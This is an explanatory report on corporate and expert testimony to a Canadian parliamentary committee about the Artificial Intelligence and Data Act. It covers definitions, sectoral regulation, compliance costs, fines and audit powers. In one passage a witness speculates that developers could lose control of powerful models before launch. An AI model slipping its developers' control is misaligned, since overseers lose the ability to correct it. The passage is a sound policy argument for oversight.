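# Business testimony on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

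## The bill, the hearings and the business witnesses

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law that would have set rules for companies that build, sell or run artificial intelligence systems. The Liberal government introduced it on June 16, 2022, as part of Bill C-27, according to the law firm Blakes in *Federal government proposes new law*. The rest of the bill would have rewritten the privacy law for private companies and created a tribunal for privacy cases. In April 2023 the House of Commons sent the bill to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). Bill C-27 died in January 2025 before Parliament had passed it.

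In between, the committee heard from executives at Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft, a few people from the much smaller Canadian AI industry, and Jim Balsillie, the former BlackBerry executive, who appeared for an advocacy group. The four large firms asked for amendments, a Canadian entrepreneur asked for rules written sector by sector, the co-founder of an AI safety company asked for a much stricter law, and Balsillie asked the government to start again.

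### The law as introduced

Most of AIDA's duties applied to "high-impact" systems, so a company would first have had to determine whether it had one. According to a Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) client bulletin, a company with such a system would have had to assess the risks of harm, take steps to reduce them, monitor whether those steps worked, keep records, publish a description of the system and report harm. Blakes noted that the bill would also have made it an offence to use a system likely to cause serious harm, or to make one available.

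Nobody could say which systems were high-impact, because the bill defined the term as a system that met criteria "established in regulations" and the government had not written the regulations. In a House debate reproduced on openparliament.ca, one MP called this a tautology and asked when Parliament would find out what the bill meant. The government planned about two years of consultation on the regulations. A company reading AIDA in 2022 could therefore see what duties it might have, but not whether the bill would apply to its systems.

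The definition of harm was much more specific, covering physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, and economic loss to an individual. Erica Ifill, a journalist, read it to the committee on December 5, 2023, and called it inadequate because it missed harm to whole communities. Her testimony is transcribed in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 101* (2023).

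AIDA also covered less than its title suggests. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, described its limits to a later committee in 2026 (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*). AIDA applied only to systems designed for interprovincial or international trade and commerce. It excluded the federal public service, the defence department and the security agencies, as well as companies supplying AI to the defence and security bodies.

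The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, whose department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had drafted the bill, would also have enforced it. An AI and Data Commissioner would have assisted, but the minister would have picked a senior public servant for the role and decided which powers to delegate. Ifill objected to this, and Conservative MP Brad Vis later asked how one department could both promote an industry and police it. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto, gave the best defence of the arrangement. She argued that a commission charged only with preventing harm would give too little weight to the benefits of AI, whereas a ministry has to balance the two. But she also thought other bodies would need to take on some of the work as the technology developed.

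Nine months after introducing the bill, the Government of Canada explained its thinking in *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, which described AIDA as the first step towards a new regulatory system. That description fits the bill's design as a framework for rules that officials would write later.

### The minister's amendments

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the bill appeared, and Scassa judges that AIDA "was not prepared for generative AI". On October 5, 2023, the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, wrote to the committee describing his planned changes, and on November 28 he sent the wording of the amendments. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sorted them into five groups: high-impact systems, international alignment, obligations along the AI value chain, general-purpose systems, and the role of the commissioner.

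The biggest change was a list. In place of a definition left wholly to regulation, the amendments named seven classes of high-impact system, as Fasken's *Bill C-27 federal government releases amendments to Canada's proposed AI law* (2023) explains. The classes took in AI for:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about providing services to people
- the processing of biometric data
- moderating or ranking content on online platforms, including search engines and social media
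- health care
- decisions by courts and similar bodies
- police work

The amendments gave companies a much clearer starting point, but the list of classes was in a schedule to the act, and the government could add, remove or reword classes by regulation. Witnesses disagreed about whether the classes were too broad. Hadfield worried that moving detail from regulations into the statute would make the law slower to adapt.

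The amendments also rewrote the definition of an AI system. The 2022 text described a system that works at least partly autonomously and processes "data related to human activities" using a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique. Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) compares this with the replacement, which described a technological system that uses a model to make inferences and generate output such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new definition dropped the list of techniques and the reference to human activities. Removing that reference, on its face, widened the definition.

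The minister's October letter proposed separate duties for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, which people can put to many uses. Gowling WLG's summary of the letter, *Details on proposed amendments Canada's Bill C-27*, says these duties would apply to those who develop such a system, those who put it on the market and those who manage its operation. The minister also wanted Canadians to be able to identify AI-generated content.

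The amendments similarly split responsibility for high-impact systems. There would be separate duties for the developer of a machine learning model intended for high-impact use, whoever makes the finished system available, and whoever runs it. For example, one company might train a model that predicts which patients need home care, a second might build it into a product, and a health authority might use the product to allocate nurses. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services welcomed the clarification, though she described it more simply as a distinction between developers, who make a system available, and deployers, who put it to use.

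The last group of changes concerned oversight. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher at the University of Toronto, said the 2022 version relied on audits that companies would administer themselves when the minister suspected a breach. The amendments gave the commissioner powers to investigate. Meta's Rachel Curran complained about these "audit and access powers", while Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, considered the power to audit one of the most important parts of the package. Tessono wanted the bill to go further and have the cabinet appoint a commissioner who could start audits, hear complaints and impose penalties.

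### Who testified for business

The hearings on AIDA resumed a week after the amendments arrived. On December 5 the Conservative MP Bernard Généreux said that members had not yet had a chance to read them. Jean-François Gagné, a witness that day, had read them on the train. The chair then pointed out that the text was already circulating.

Todd Bailey of Scale AI and Nicole Janssen of AltaML testified on January 29, 2024, although the official transcript of meeting 106, the committee's *Evidence Number 106* (2024), is dated January 11. The meeting opened on that earlier date with an argument about cellphone bills. The chair suspended it without a vote and resumed it on January 29, under the same number, to hear witnesses on Bill C-27. Janssen's connection failed a few sentences into her statement, and the committee moved on and never got back to her. It spent the end of the session on another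 motion about cellphone prices.

The four large firms appeared together before the committee on February 7 (*Evidence Number 109*, 2024), and Balsillie appeared a week later (*Evidence Number 111*, 2024).

| Date | Witness | Role | Overall position on AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 5, 2023 | Jean-François Gagné | AI adviser; founder of Element AI | Pass a precise base, with detailed rules for each sector |
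| Dec. 5, 2023 | Adrian Schauer | Chief executive, AlayaCare (home-care software) | Supports the framework; wary of putting too much responsibility for bias on developers |
| Dec. 5, 2023 | Jérémie Harris | Co-founder, Gladstone AI (AI safety) | Make it stricter, with a ban on models above a set level of computing power until developers prove them safe |
| Jan. 29, 2024 | Todd Bailey | Chief intellectual property officer and general counsel, Scale AI; spoke as an individual | Regulate, but study AIDA apart from the privacy parts and tighten the definitions |
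| Jan. 29, 2024 | Nicole Janssen | Co-chief executive, AltaML (custom AI software) | Necessary, and "a solid step in the right direction" |
| Feb. 7, 2024 | Nicole Foster | Amazon Web Services | Amend: narrow the high-impact definition |
| Feb. 7, 2024 | Jeanette Patell | Google Canada | Amend: fit duties to the risk of each use |
| Feb. 7, 2024 | Rachel Curran | Meta | Amend: take out content moderation, lighten general-purpose duties |
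| Feb. 7, 2024 | Amanda Craig | Microsoft | Amend: separate levels of risk, rethink criminal penalties |
| Feb. 14, 2024 | Jim Balsillie | Founder, Centre for Digital Rights | Take AIDA out of Bill C-27 and start again |

Alexandre Shee, whom the chair introduced as an industry expert, also appeared on December 7, in the committee's *Evidence Number 102* (2023).

Some of these people were business witnesses only in a loose sense. Balsillie came as the founder of a digital rights group, and his complaints overlapped with those of Tessono, who sat on the same panel. Scale AI supports other companies' AI projects, and Balsillie told the committee that its money comes from ISED and the Quebec government. Gagné had sold Element AI in 2021 and testified as an individual. Schauer was the only head of a Canadian company selling AI products in the table who gave a full opening statement.

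### The argument over consultation

Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, opened the questioning on February 7 by asking the four large firms for a yes-or-no answer on whether the government had consulted them before tabling the bill. Foster, Curran and Craig said no. Patell said that, to her knowledge, the government had not consulted Google either. Perkins found the lack of consultation shocking.

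Critics outside industry also objected to the lack of consultation. Ifill told the committee that the government had held no public consultations and that there was no public record of what its AI advisory council had discussed. Tessono pointed to the Assembly of First Nations, which had reminded the committee of the government's commitment to develop laws in consultation with Indigenous peoples, a process AIDA had not gone through.

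Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, answered them on February 14. According to openparliament.ca, he said the committee had heard 86 witnesses over 20 meetings and received 59 written briefs. He also said the department and ministry had held more than 300 meetings and consultations, and that there would be two more years of consultations on the regulations. He said the facts did not support the claim that there had been no consultation.

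This is a fair reply to anyone who said the government had talked to nobody, but it mostly does not address the complaint, because the witnesses, hearings and briefs all came after the bill was in Parliament, when the government had already chosen its approach. Turnbull's figures also covered all of Bill C-27, including privacy, so they do not show how much of the effort went to AI. Departmental meetings with companies, however many, are not a public consultation. Looking back in 2026, Scassa allowed that some discussions might have taken place behind the scenes before June 2022. But she said the bill surprised industry, academics and civil society, and she thought the lack of public consultation had created misconceptions that made it very hard to move forward.

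Balsillie and Bailey also gave different accounts of how heavily industry was represented. Balsillie, citing Andrew Clement's January 31 testimony, said that the government had exaggerated its number of meetings and held a disproportionate share of them with industry. Two weeks earlier, Bailey had told the committee that AI businesses made up just 5% of its witnesses. Both claims can be true, since Balsillie was talking about the department's meetings and Bailey about the committee's hearings. Based on Turnbull's total of 86, Bailey's 5% would be about four people.

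The Canadian Chamber of Commerce took Bailey's side in a letter asking for more hearings. It complained that the committee had set aside only five hearings on AIDA after the minister's amendments, and that businesses could testify at only one of them, on February 7. The second complaint is not literally true, since Schauer testified for AlayaCare on December 5, a week after the amendments, and the committee tried to hear AltaML in January. The Chamber's underlying point, that small and medium-sized Canadian companies had little say, is much better supported, because the February 7 panel consisted of four American multinationals.

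### The end of the bill

None of the proposed changes became law. Bill C-27 was still before Parliament when the session ended in January 2025. Prorogation, the formal closing of a session, ends government bills that have not passed, so AIDA lapsed along with the bill's privacy reforms. A year later, Scassa told the committee's successor that it now seemed clear from the signals that the government would not bring AIDA back.

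## Which AI systems the law should cover

The four large firms complained mainly that AIDA would regulate too much. They argued that the risk of an AI system depends on what people use it for. The classes on the minister's list cover whole areas of activity, such as employment or police work, and all of them include harmless uses. Companies would therefore spend money and staff time assessing systems that could hardly hurt anyone, and have less of both for the dangerous ones.

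Most witnesses agreed that an AI system's risk depends on where and how it is used. Foster told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the same technology can be low-risk in one setting and high-risk in another. Bianca Wylie of Digital Public, who was scathing about both the bill and the AI industry, agreed that harm always depends on context. Her example, in the committee's *Evidence, Number 102* (2023), was medical data, which is safe with your doctor but dangerous with somebody else. Harris was the main exception, because he thought some risks come from the model itself.

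Whether the classes really catch harmless uses is harder to say. The firms gave these examples:

- Foster asked whether autocorrect would be high-impact when a police officer uses it to fill out a traffic violation.
- She also described a job interview held over a video platform, where the AI finds the candidate's face and perhaps blurs the background.
- John Weigelt, Microsoft Canada's technology officer, had spoken to an insurance underwriter who gave AI only the simplest 10% of claims and left the rest to people. He asked whether even those would count as high-impact.

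Whether a system counts as high-impact depends on the bill's wording. According to *Proposed Amendments to AIDA* (2023), a markup of the bill by the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, a system would be high-impact if "at least one of the intended uses" could reasonably be said to fall within a listed class. Ordinary autocorrect is intended for anyone who types, so it probably doesn't become a police system when an officer uses it. Report-writing software sold to police forces with autocorrect built in is harder to classify.

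The insurance example is the strongest of the three. Deciding a claim, even an easy one, looks like a decision about providing a service to a person, and the definition doesn't exempt easy claims. An industry submission of March 1, 2024, in Canada Commons' *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), objected to the breadth of the word "services" in that class. In *Government proposals to amend AIDA* (2023), the lawyer Barry Sookman had already made a more general complaint about the minister's October letter, that the government still wasn't ready to say how much risk made a system high-impact.

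### Microsoft's delivery routes

Craig said AIDA would apply the same rules to AI that decides whether to approve a mortgage and AI that plans package delivery routes. She added that a restaurant chain's inventory system would face the same requirements as facial recognition.

Taken literally, this claim is wrong. Hemmadi (2024), in *Tech giants to Ottawa*, pointed out the next day that logistics was not a covered category, and neither was restaurant inventory. Mortgage approval would probably have fallen under the services class. The law firm Cassels notes that even in the 2022 text, most obligations applied only to high-impact systems.

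Craig gave a better argument when Perkins asked what she had meant by "low-risk". She meant general-purpose systems, which she thought the amendments defined so broadly that they could cover much ordinary technology. Separate duties applied to these systems, so a company could have obligations under AIDA without running anything in the seven classes. According to the business news site The Logic, developers would have to assess a general-purpose system's risks and take steps to reduce them before launching it.

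Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal member, told the committee in December that the amendments set tasks to complete before a high-impact or general-purpose system went on the market. They included an assessment of adverse effects and a test of whether the measures against harm and bias worked. The bill's two sets of duties therefore overlapped a good deal, and Curran put the complaint more accurately than Craig when she said the general-purpose regime "more closely resembles the requirements for truly high-impact systems".

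The delivery example is still wrong, because a program built only to plan routes is not a general-purpose system. A courier company that used a general-purpose model to plan its routes might have been in the position Craig described, since the minister also wanted duties for those who manage such a system's operation. Perkins made a similar mistake about a seafood company in his riding that uses AI to tell surf clams from scallops. He thought the system would become general-purpose if other companies bought it, but it would still have only one purpose.

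Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had already rejected the idea that AIDA would apply to everyone, everywhere, saying that the seven classes made it specific. She was right about the law as a whole, but her reply doesn't address the problem that each class would put trivial and dangerous uses under the same label.

To address this, Ashley Casovan suggested adding something like a matrix to AIDA, which would match types of impact and degrees of harm to the precautions required. She had led work on the federal government's own directive on automated decisions, which sorts systems into four levels of impact, and by 2023 she ran the AI governance centre at an association of privacy professionals. She did not work for the firms that objected to the law's breadth, but she supported the best part of their objection.

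### Where to draw the line

Meta and Google wanted a material harm threshold, so that the law would regulate only systems that could cause serious enough harm. The amended bill's definition of harm still set no minimum. Patell thought this might only need a drafting fix, because other parts of the bill already referred to significant or material harm. Curran suggested combining the threshold with a list of uses that worried Parliament, such as health care services or election disinformation.

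Neither said how serious harm would have to be to count as "material." A company would also need to do some assessment, though presumably a much shorter one, to learn whether it was under the threshold.

The other proposals relied less on a single cut-off. Patell suggested giving regulators factors to weigh, including the nature, severity and probability of harm and the scale of use. Craig described three categories of "sensitive use" from Microsoft's internal reviews: systems that affect a person's life opportunities, physical or psychological safety, or human rights. Foster said she would start with meaningful decisions that may affect someone's human rights, health or safety.

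Turnbull noticed that the firms' tests were not quite the same. Foster's job interview is a useful way to compare them, especially next to a more worrying use of AI in hiring:

| Test | Video call that blurs the background | Software that scores the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's list: is an intended use in a listed class? | Probably not under employment, if the software plays no part in the decision; the biometric class is another possible route | Yes |
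| Meta and Google: could it cause material harm? | No, unless it fails badly for some candidates | Yes, it could cost someone a job |
| Microsoft: does it affect life opportunities, safety or human rights? | Unclear | Yes |
| Google: how severe, likely and widespread is the harm? | Mild and unlikely, though very many people use the software | Potentially severe |
| Amazon: does it make a meaningful decision about rights, health or safety? | No | Probably, because hiring raises human rights issues |

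Amazon's test gives the clearest answer for the video call, because the software makes no decisions. Microsoft's test is the least helpful, because its first category covers "any system that has an impact on life opportunity", which, read literally, is no narrower than the minister's employment class. That wording may be fine for choosing which projects get a closer look inside one company, but it would need more work before it could define a law's scope.

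The material harm threshold works well enough for the video call, but a system that did slight harm to each of several million people might never reach it, because AIDA counted harm to individuals. Patell's factors would work better for such a system because they include scale.

Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois member, asked whether it wasn't normal for elected legislators to define high impact differently from industry. Foster said it was "perfectly legitimate", but she was concerned that Canadian companies would have to spend their limited resources on complex assessments that might not be necessary.

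### Content moderation and ranking

Meta objected in particular to the class for systems that moderate and rank online content. Curran said these systems were not inherently high-risk, and that Parliament should deal with harmful content in the online harms bill the government was preparing. The class would cover Facebook's feed, but she said it would also cover a Canadian company's automated system for ranking camping gear for shoppers.

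Perkins asked whether the class was a back door to Bill C-11, the online streaming law. Curran said yes, though she wasn't sure it was deliberate. Department officials had told her that the provision was meant to deal with problems such as misinformation. In that case, she argued, Parliament should openly debate where to draw the line.

Garon then asked her whether Meta also chooses what people see on the internet. "Yes, it does," she said. Meta's systems pick up signals about what interests each user, and users can click on a post to find out why they are seeing it. She feared that heavy regulation of ranking would eventually leave what Meta showed to Canadians "up to government regulators".

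This fear goes further than the bill, because requiring a company to assess a ranking system for risk and keep records about it does not give an official the power to choose posts. Curran's milder claim, that the obligations would affect how the systems work, is more convincing, since a company that has to reduce a risk in its ranking will usually have to change the ranking. But Garon's question shows why that isn't a decisive objection. Meta already chooses how to rank posts for millions of people, so the issue is whether it should have to examine the effects of those choices.

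Curran told Garon that self-regulation was not the right approach and that Meta would love policymakers to set the rules on misinformation, since its staff argue about them every day. Garon thought it was somewhat contradictory to reject content rules in one bill and welcome them in another. Curran answered that content is a constitutionally sensitive subject with federal and provincial aspects, and that it could not be properly debated as a clause in an AI bill.

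Other witnesses gave reasons to keep some kind of oversight. Gagné, who shared many of the firms' worries about breadth, was very concerned as a parent that recommendation tools might make children compulsive and dependent. Tessono told the committee that such systems expose children to explicit or mentally harmful content. When Vis asked her about the large firms' criticism of this class, she didn't defend the class but said the dispute reflected a lack of conversation between the departments working on online harms and the people handling AIDA. Her answer is close to Curran's point about using the right bill, but she didn't conclude that ranking is low-risk.

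### Amazon's case for sector regulators

Foster said that managing risk depends on the data, the people affected and the setting, so trying to do it in one law for the whole economy was "a bit of a fool's errand". She wanted Health Canada to look at AI in health care and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions to look at AI in banking, because they already understand the risks in those fields. Parliament could then pass a "backstop" law to cover whatever they missed. She and Patell pointed to the United Kingdom, which was starting with its existing regulators.

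Curran added that Meta had previously argued for a sectoral approach too. She thought Parliament could act faster through other laws than through AIDA: the Criminal Code for deepfakes, the Canada Elections Act for election disinformation and the Copyright Act for the use of creators' work.

Support for regulating AI by sector or use extended beyond large companies. Gagné compared AI to energy, where oil, natural gas and electricity each have their own rules, and he wanted each industry to help write its own AI rules. Schauer also preferred to regulate AI in the field where people use it. He worried that a rule written to stop biased predictive policing could harm health care software if it applied to the underlying model. Wylie, who wanted the committee to strike AIDA from Bill C-27, would have started with the minister responsible for each sector.

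Turnbull replied that government could not predict every use. He put this to Curran on February 7, and a week later he said that an approach based on use and context was interesting but impractical for legislation. Tessono disagreed, saying that companies were already deploying these systems and that government could build a flexible framework from the existing uses. Her argument is stronger, because the minister's own schedule was a list of uses that the government could amend later. If listing uses is impractical, that objection applies to the schedule too. But Tessono also disagreed with Amazon about coverage. She thought the EU's law covered more systems than AIDA did, and she wanted Canada to ban some systems outright.

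Jennifer Quaid, also a law professor at the University of Ottawa, questioned whether Canada had to choose between general and sector-specific rules. She said Europe has both, with separate rules for sectors such as transportation, and that Canada could do the same. This is a good answer to Foster, who also wanted a backstop law. They disagreed mostly about the order. Foster would wait to see what the regulators missed, while Quaid thought Canada was already late and needed the general law first.

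Waiting is a problem if existing laws have large gaps. Casovan agreed that government should update existing laws for AI, but said this would leave many systems and settings unaddressed. According to Hemmadi, ISED also argued that a new law would fill gaps in existing rules.

Near the end of the February 7 hearing, Garon said the firms' testimony had confused him. They had said that Canada should regulate AI quickly, but then criticized Bill C-27 and suggested changing a long list of other laws, which he said would take endless legislative work. He asked whether this was "a rather clever way" of saying that they wanted no regulation at all.

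Foster said no and argued that some regulators might already have the powers they needed. Garon doubted that Health Canada, which sometimes had trouble regulating medication, had the expertise to do this quickly. Foster replied that such regulators could still act sooner than the government could pass AIDA, write the regulations and learn the field. Garon then asked each company for a list of the statutes it would change, and Foster called that "a significant undertaking".

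His suspicion fits some of the firms better than others. Curran said that passing something was a good idea and that AIDA in its original form was "a pretty good bill". Craig wanted to move quickly with amendments. Foster, by contrast, said the law wouldn't change much about how her company approached responsible AI, and her plan would have delayed a general law the longest. Her answer about the list also doesn't help her case, because if changing existing laws is the faster route, somebody has to be able to say which laws to change.

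### Harris and the limit on computing power

Some business witnesses thought AIDA covered too little. Harris, of Gladstone AI, told the committee that nobody could predict a model's capabilities before building it. More computing power tends to produce more capable models, and he expected future ones to help people design biological weapons or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. He therefore wanted AIDA to ban the development of models above a set level of computing power until the developer could prove they lacked certain dangerous capabilities.

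This was also his answer to the case for regulating by sector. The same chatbot might help with health care today and space exploration tomorrow, so regulating only its applications would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole". He also wanted rules for applications, because he thought the two approaches worked well together.

Harris acknowledged that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, and a model trained on biological data could become dangerous with less of it. He therefore wanted regulators to set the threshold, rather than having it written into the statute. Gagné added that a developer can also use computing power after training, while a model is running, to make it perform as if it were ten times bigger.

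Perkins later asked Microsoft whether the bill should let the government regulate by computing power. Microsoft's Weigelt advised against it. He noted that the European Union had set such a metric, but said that small language models were improving and that open-source developers were building very powerful ones. He suggested looking at what models can do instead.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because Harris also cared about capabilities. His proposal would have let a developer go ahead after showing that its model lacked dangerous ones. He used computing power to decide which developers had to show this, and a developer knows that figure before training begins. A computing threshold also spares small firms. Harris put the computing cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, at between $40 million and $150 million, and said anyone who could afford that could afford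 "a little auditing". But as Weigelt's objection shows, the threshold would miss a small model with a dangerous capability.

Harris also wanted rules on open release, where a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. On his reading, AIDA would have allowed him to train a model that designs and carries out crippling malware attacks and then give it away. The bill made it an offence to make a dangerous system available, but only if someone's use of it then caused serious harm or substantial property damage, so the release alone would not have been an offence. A prosecution at that point would not retrieve the copies already downloaded. Gagné said bad actors would also be hard to stop because they could put their model online from the country next door.

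Harris also wanted AIDA to cover research and development explicitly. A powerful model is worth stealing before its launch, and he said the leading labs could not withstand a sustained campaign by a foreign state. He thought developers could also lose control of a model before launch. A law that applied only once a product reached the market would miss both problems.

### Shee, Schauer and the division of duties

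Shee, an executive at a multinational AI company, wanted the law to also cover the people who collect and label the data that AI systems learn from. He said that data collection, annotation and engineering make up 80% of the work in AI and that AIDA did not regulate them. The amendments required companies to keep records of the data they used, but not to disclose how they had obtained it.

Shee described a 15-year-old in Pakistan, interviewed by *Wired*, who did AI training tasks that paid as little as one cent. The tasks required unpaid research, so the boy needed five or six hours to complete an hour of paid work, for about two dollars. Shee wanted companies to disclose how they collect and label data, whether identifiable employees or contractors do the work, and what they have done to rule out child and forced labour. He modelled the proposal on Bill S-211, Canada's recent law on forced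 labour in supply chains. He argued that the burden would be small because companies already write instructions for this work.

The case for disclosure on labour grounds is strong. Shee also said disclosure would lead to fairer and better AI systems, which is plausible, but he offered much less evidence for that. Casovan agreed that the supply chain was often opaque and warned that it can be quite difficult to find out where data came from.

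Schauer was concerned about who should answer for a biased result. AlayaCare sells to public health authorities as well as private providers, and he accepted that a model for allocating health care resources would be high-impact. He imagined such a model producing the result that left-handed people could get by with slightly less home care, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. He thought the developer should choose representative training data and be open about how the system works, while the organization using it should be responsible for how it allocates care.

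This division is sensible, but it suits a company that develops software, and it depends on good records. Quaid warned that a badly drawn division could create "structural immunity from accountability", because investigators could not find out who had decided what.

A further problem arises when the user is a public body. Castets-Renard explained that Bill C-27 could regulate companies that sell facial recognition to the police, but not how the police use it, because the bill focuses on trade. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a public health authority that buys AlayaCare's software. If Parliament had moved duties from the developer to that kind of user, AIDA would not have covered those duties at all.

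## Compliance costs, penalties and alignment with other countries

The large firms expected complying with AIDA to be expensive. Foster told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, and that a company with a very high-risk system would probably then want an outside auditor to check the result. Curran called the compliance costs "incredibly high".

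Foster gave no source for her figure. She didn't say who had paid it, for what kind of system or under which country's law, and no member asked her. Since she referred only to "some" assessments, she could be right about the most complicated systems even if a typical assessment cost far less.

There seems to be no independent estimate of what AIDA would have cost companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, argued in its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024) that compliance costs would raise the price of AI software, so Canadians would produce and use less of it. ITIF is probably right about the direction of these effects, but their size would have depended on how high the costs were, which nobody knew.

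Compliance costs would have been hard to estimate accurately because companies would have had to carry out most of their duties "in accordance with the regulations", and no regulations existed. In a guide to the amendments, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry said that a low-risk use within a high-impact class would need only minimal effort to reduce its risks. The amendments would also have required the commissioner to consider a company's size when enforcing the law. But every new high-impact system would have needed an impact assessment, tests, a manual and records.

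Craig's complaint about outside audits was more specific, and the amendments mostly support it. A qualified third party would have had to assess whether a company had met its obligations before a general-purpose system first went on the market. High-impact systems had no such requirement, which is odd, because a company could have launched software for rejecting job applicants without any outside assessment. However, the duty fell on whoever first made the general-purpose system available. A restaurant chain using another company's model would normally not have had to pay for an assessment, unless it had reason to believe that the supplier had skipped one.

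The large firms were also doing some of this work already. Craig said Microsoft had spent seven years on its internal rules for responsible AI, and Foster expected AIDA mostly to add compliance work. For companies like these, the law would have added the cost of extra records and outside checks rather than the full cost of assessing their systems.

Garon asked Curran whether a company loses money by holding itself to higher ethical standards than its competitors. She said no, because people's trust is valuable, but she thought there would be a cost if Canada set its legal standard far above those of peer countries. Whether that concern applied to AIDA depends on how the act compared with foreign laws, starting with its penalties.

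### Fines and criminal offences

The firms' most alarming number was a fine of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. It applied only to a few serious offences. The text of the bill, in AGORA's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022), contains three separate kinds of penalty:

- **Administrative penalties**, meant to encourage compliance and not to punish. The bill left the amounts to regulation.
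- **Offences for breaking the main duties**, such as failing to assess a system's risks, or for obstructing or misleading officials. The maximum fine for a company was $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater.
- **General offences**, with a maximum of $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater. A company committed one if it used personal information for AI while knowing or believing that it came from a crime. It also committed one if it made a system available while knowing that serious harm was likely, or being reckless about it, and the harm then happened. The last was releasing a system to defraud the public, if it caused someone substantial economic loss.

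These maximums applied to prosecution by indictment, the more serious route in Canadian criminal law. The maximums on summary conviction, the simpler route, were lower. Individuals could go to prison for up to five years less a day, but only for the general offences. A company that had broken one of the main duties could avoid conviction by showing it had exercised due diligence, and the government could not pursue the same act as both a violation and an offence.

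On February 7, Vis asked the four firms whether they knew of any other AI law with a fine like the act's 5% fine. None of them did. Foster said she wasn't aware of any jurisdiction with "such stringent fines or penalties".

But European Union negotiators had agreed on higher fines in December. Three weeks before the hearing, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI law 'could set standard'* (2024) reported that fines under the EU's AI Act would go up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. According to DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*, the final act sets the maximum at 7% for prohibited practices, 3% for other breaches, such as those involving high-risk systems, and 1% for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information.

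For a company with C$2 billion in global revenue, the percentages exceed the fixed amounts in both laws, so the maximums would be:

| Penalty | Type | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA: violation | Administrative | Unknown, because the bill left it to regulation |
| AIDA: breaking a main duty or obstructing officials | Criminal | C$60 million on indictment; C$40 million on summary conviction |
| AIDA: general offences | Criminal | C$100 million on indictment; C$80 million on summary conviction |
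| EU: prohibited practice | Chiefly administrative | C$140 million |
| EU: other breaches, including high-risk duties | Chiefly administrative | C$60 million |
| EU: incorrect or misleading information | Chiefly administrative | C$20 million |

So the two laws had the same 3% maximum for an ordinary failure to comply. In the firms' defence, the EU had not formally adopted its act by February 7, and Vis was asking about a criminal fine. But Craig and Curran had both compared AIDA with the EU act earlier in the hearing, so it is surprising that neither mentioned the 7%.

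Patell added that the test was "a likelihood to contravene", which went beyond what Google usually saw. That phrase comes from the amended audit power, and the 5% fine would not have applied to a likely contravention.

The firms had a better argument about criminal law. Craig said that no other OECD jurisdiction used criminal penalties in this way. She gave no evidence for this broad claim, but the EU act does rely mainly on administrative fines. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), which applies the EU act in Ireland, leaves administrative fines to adjudicators but also creates some offences. Under AIDA, a court could have convicted a company for a compliance failure that hurt nobody.

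Foster thought the criminal provisions would have a chilling effect, especially if the duties were unclear. The minister's amendments made this problem somewhat worse because they kept the same fines but added more duties that companies could be fined for breaching. For example, a company whose chatbot let customers think they were talking to a person would have committed an offence with the 3% maximum fine. The due diligence defence would have helped, but companies would have found it hard to show diligence in following rules that officials had not finished writing.

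AIDA's maximum fines for small companies were also much higher than the EU act's. A company with C$5 million in revenue could have faced a fine of up to C$10 million for breaking a main duty under AIDA. The EU act limits fines for small and medium-sized firms to a fixed amount or a percentage of revenue, whichever is lower. For a breach with a 3% limit, the same company's maximum fine would be about C$150,000.

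AIDA's drafters left its penalties unfinished, although Perkins joked that they had known how to penalize something they couldn't define. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) explains that the privacy part of the same bill capped administrative penalties at $10 million or 3% of global revenue. AIDA set no cap on its own administrative penalties.

### Meta's objection to remote access

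Curran told the committee that the AI commissioner would be able to access the companies' data remotely "without any concern for privacy or protection of that data". She called the power unprecedented in liberal democracies and even in countries that are not liberal.

The power she objected to came from the amendments. The original bill left audits to the company or an auditor it hired, but the amendments would also have let the commissioner conduct the audit, enter business premises, use the computers there, copy data and test AI systems. Connecting remotely would have counted as entering the premises.

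The phrase "without any concern" is wrong, because the powers had limits. The commissioner needed reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the law or was likely to. Remote access to a place closed to the public required the knowledge of the owner or person in charge, and could last only as long as the audit needed. The minister and commissioner also had to protect confidential business information.

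Curran had reason to worry about users' data. The amendments confirmed that the commissioner could demand personal information, and the remote access didn't require a company's consent as long as the company knew about it. The power to enter did not require a warrant. The amendments also made it easier to pass information on. The original bill let the minister share personal information with another regulator only if this was necessary to enforce that regulator's law and the regulator had first agreed in writing to keep the information confidential. Under the amendments, the commissioner only had to be satisfied that the regulator would keep it confidential.

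The powers described as "unprecedented" had a precedent in Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, its main privacy law, which already gave national authorities access to companies' premises and equipment and to the personal data they held. Canada could have kept the audits and tightened AIDA's safeguards, for example by requiring a warrant before the commissioner copied users' data. Without audits, the commissioner would see only what a company chose to hand over and would have difficulty catching one that was hiding something.

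### Brian Masse on foreign fines

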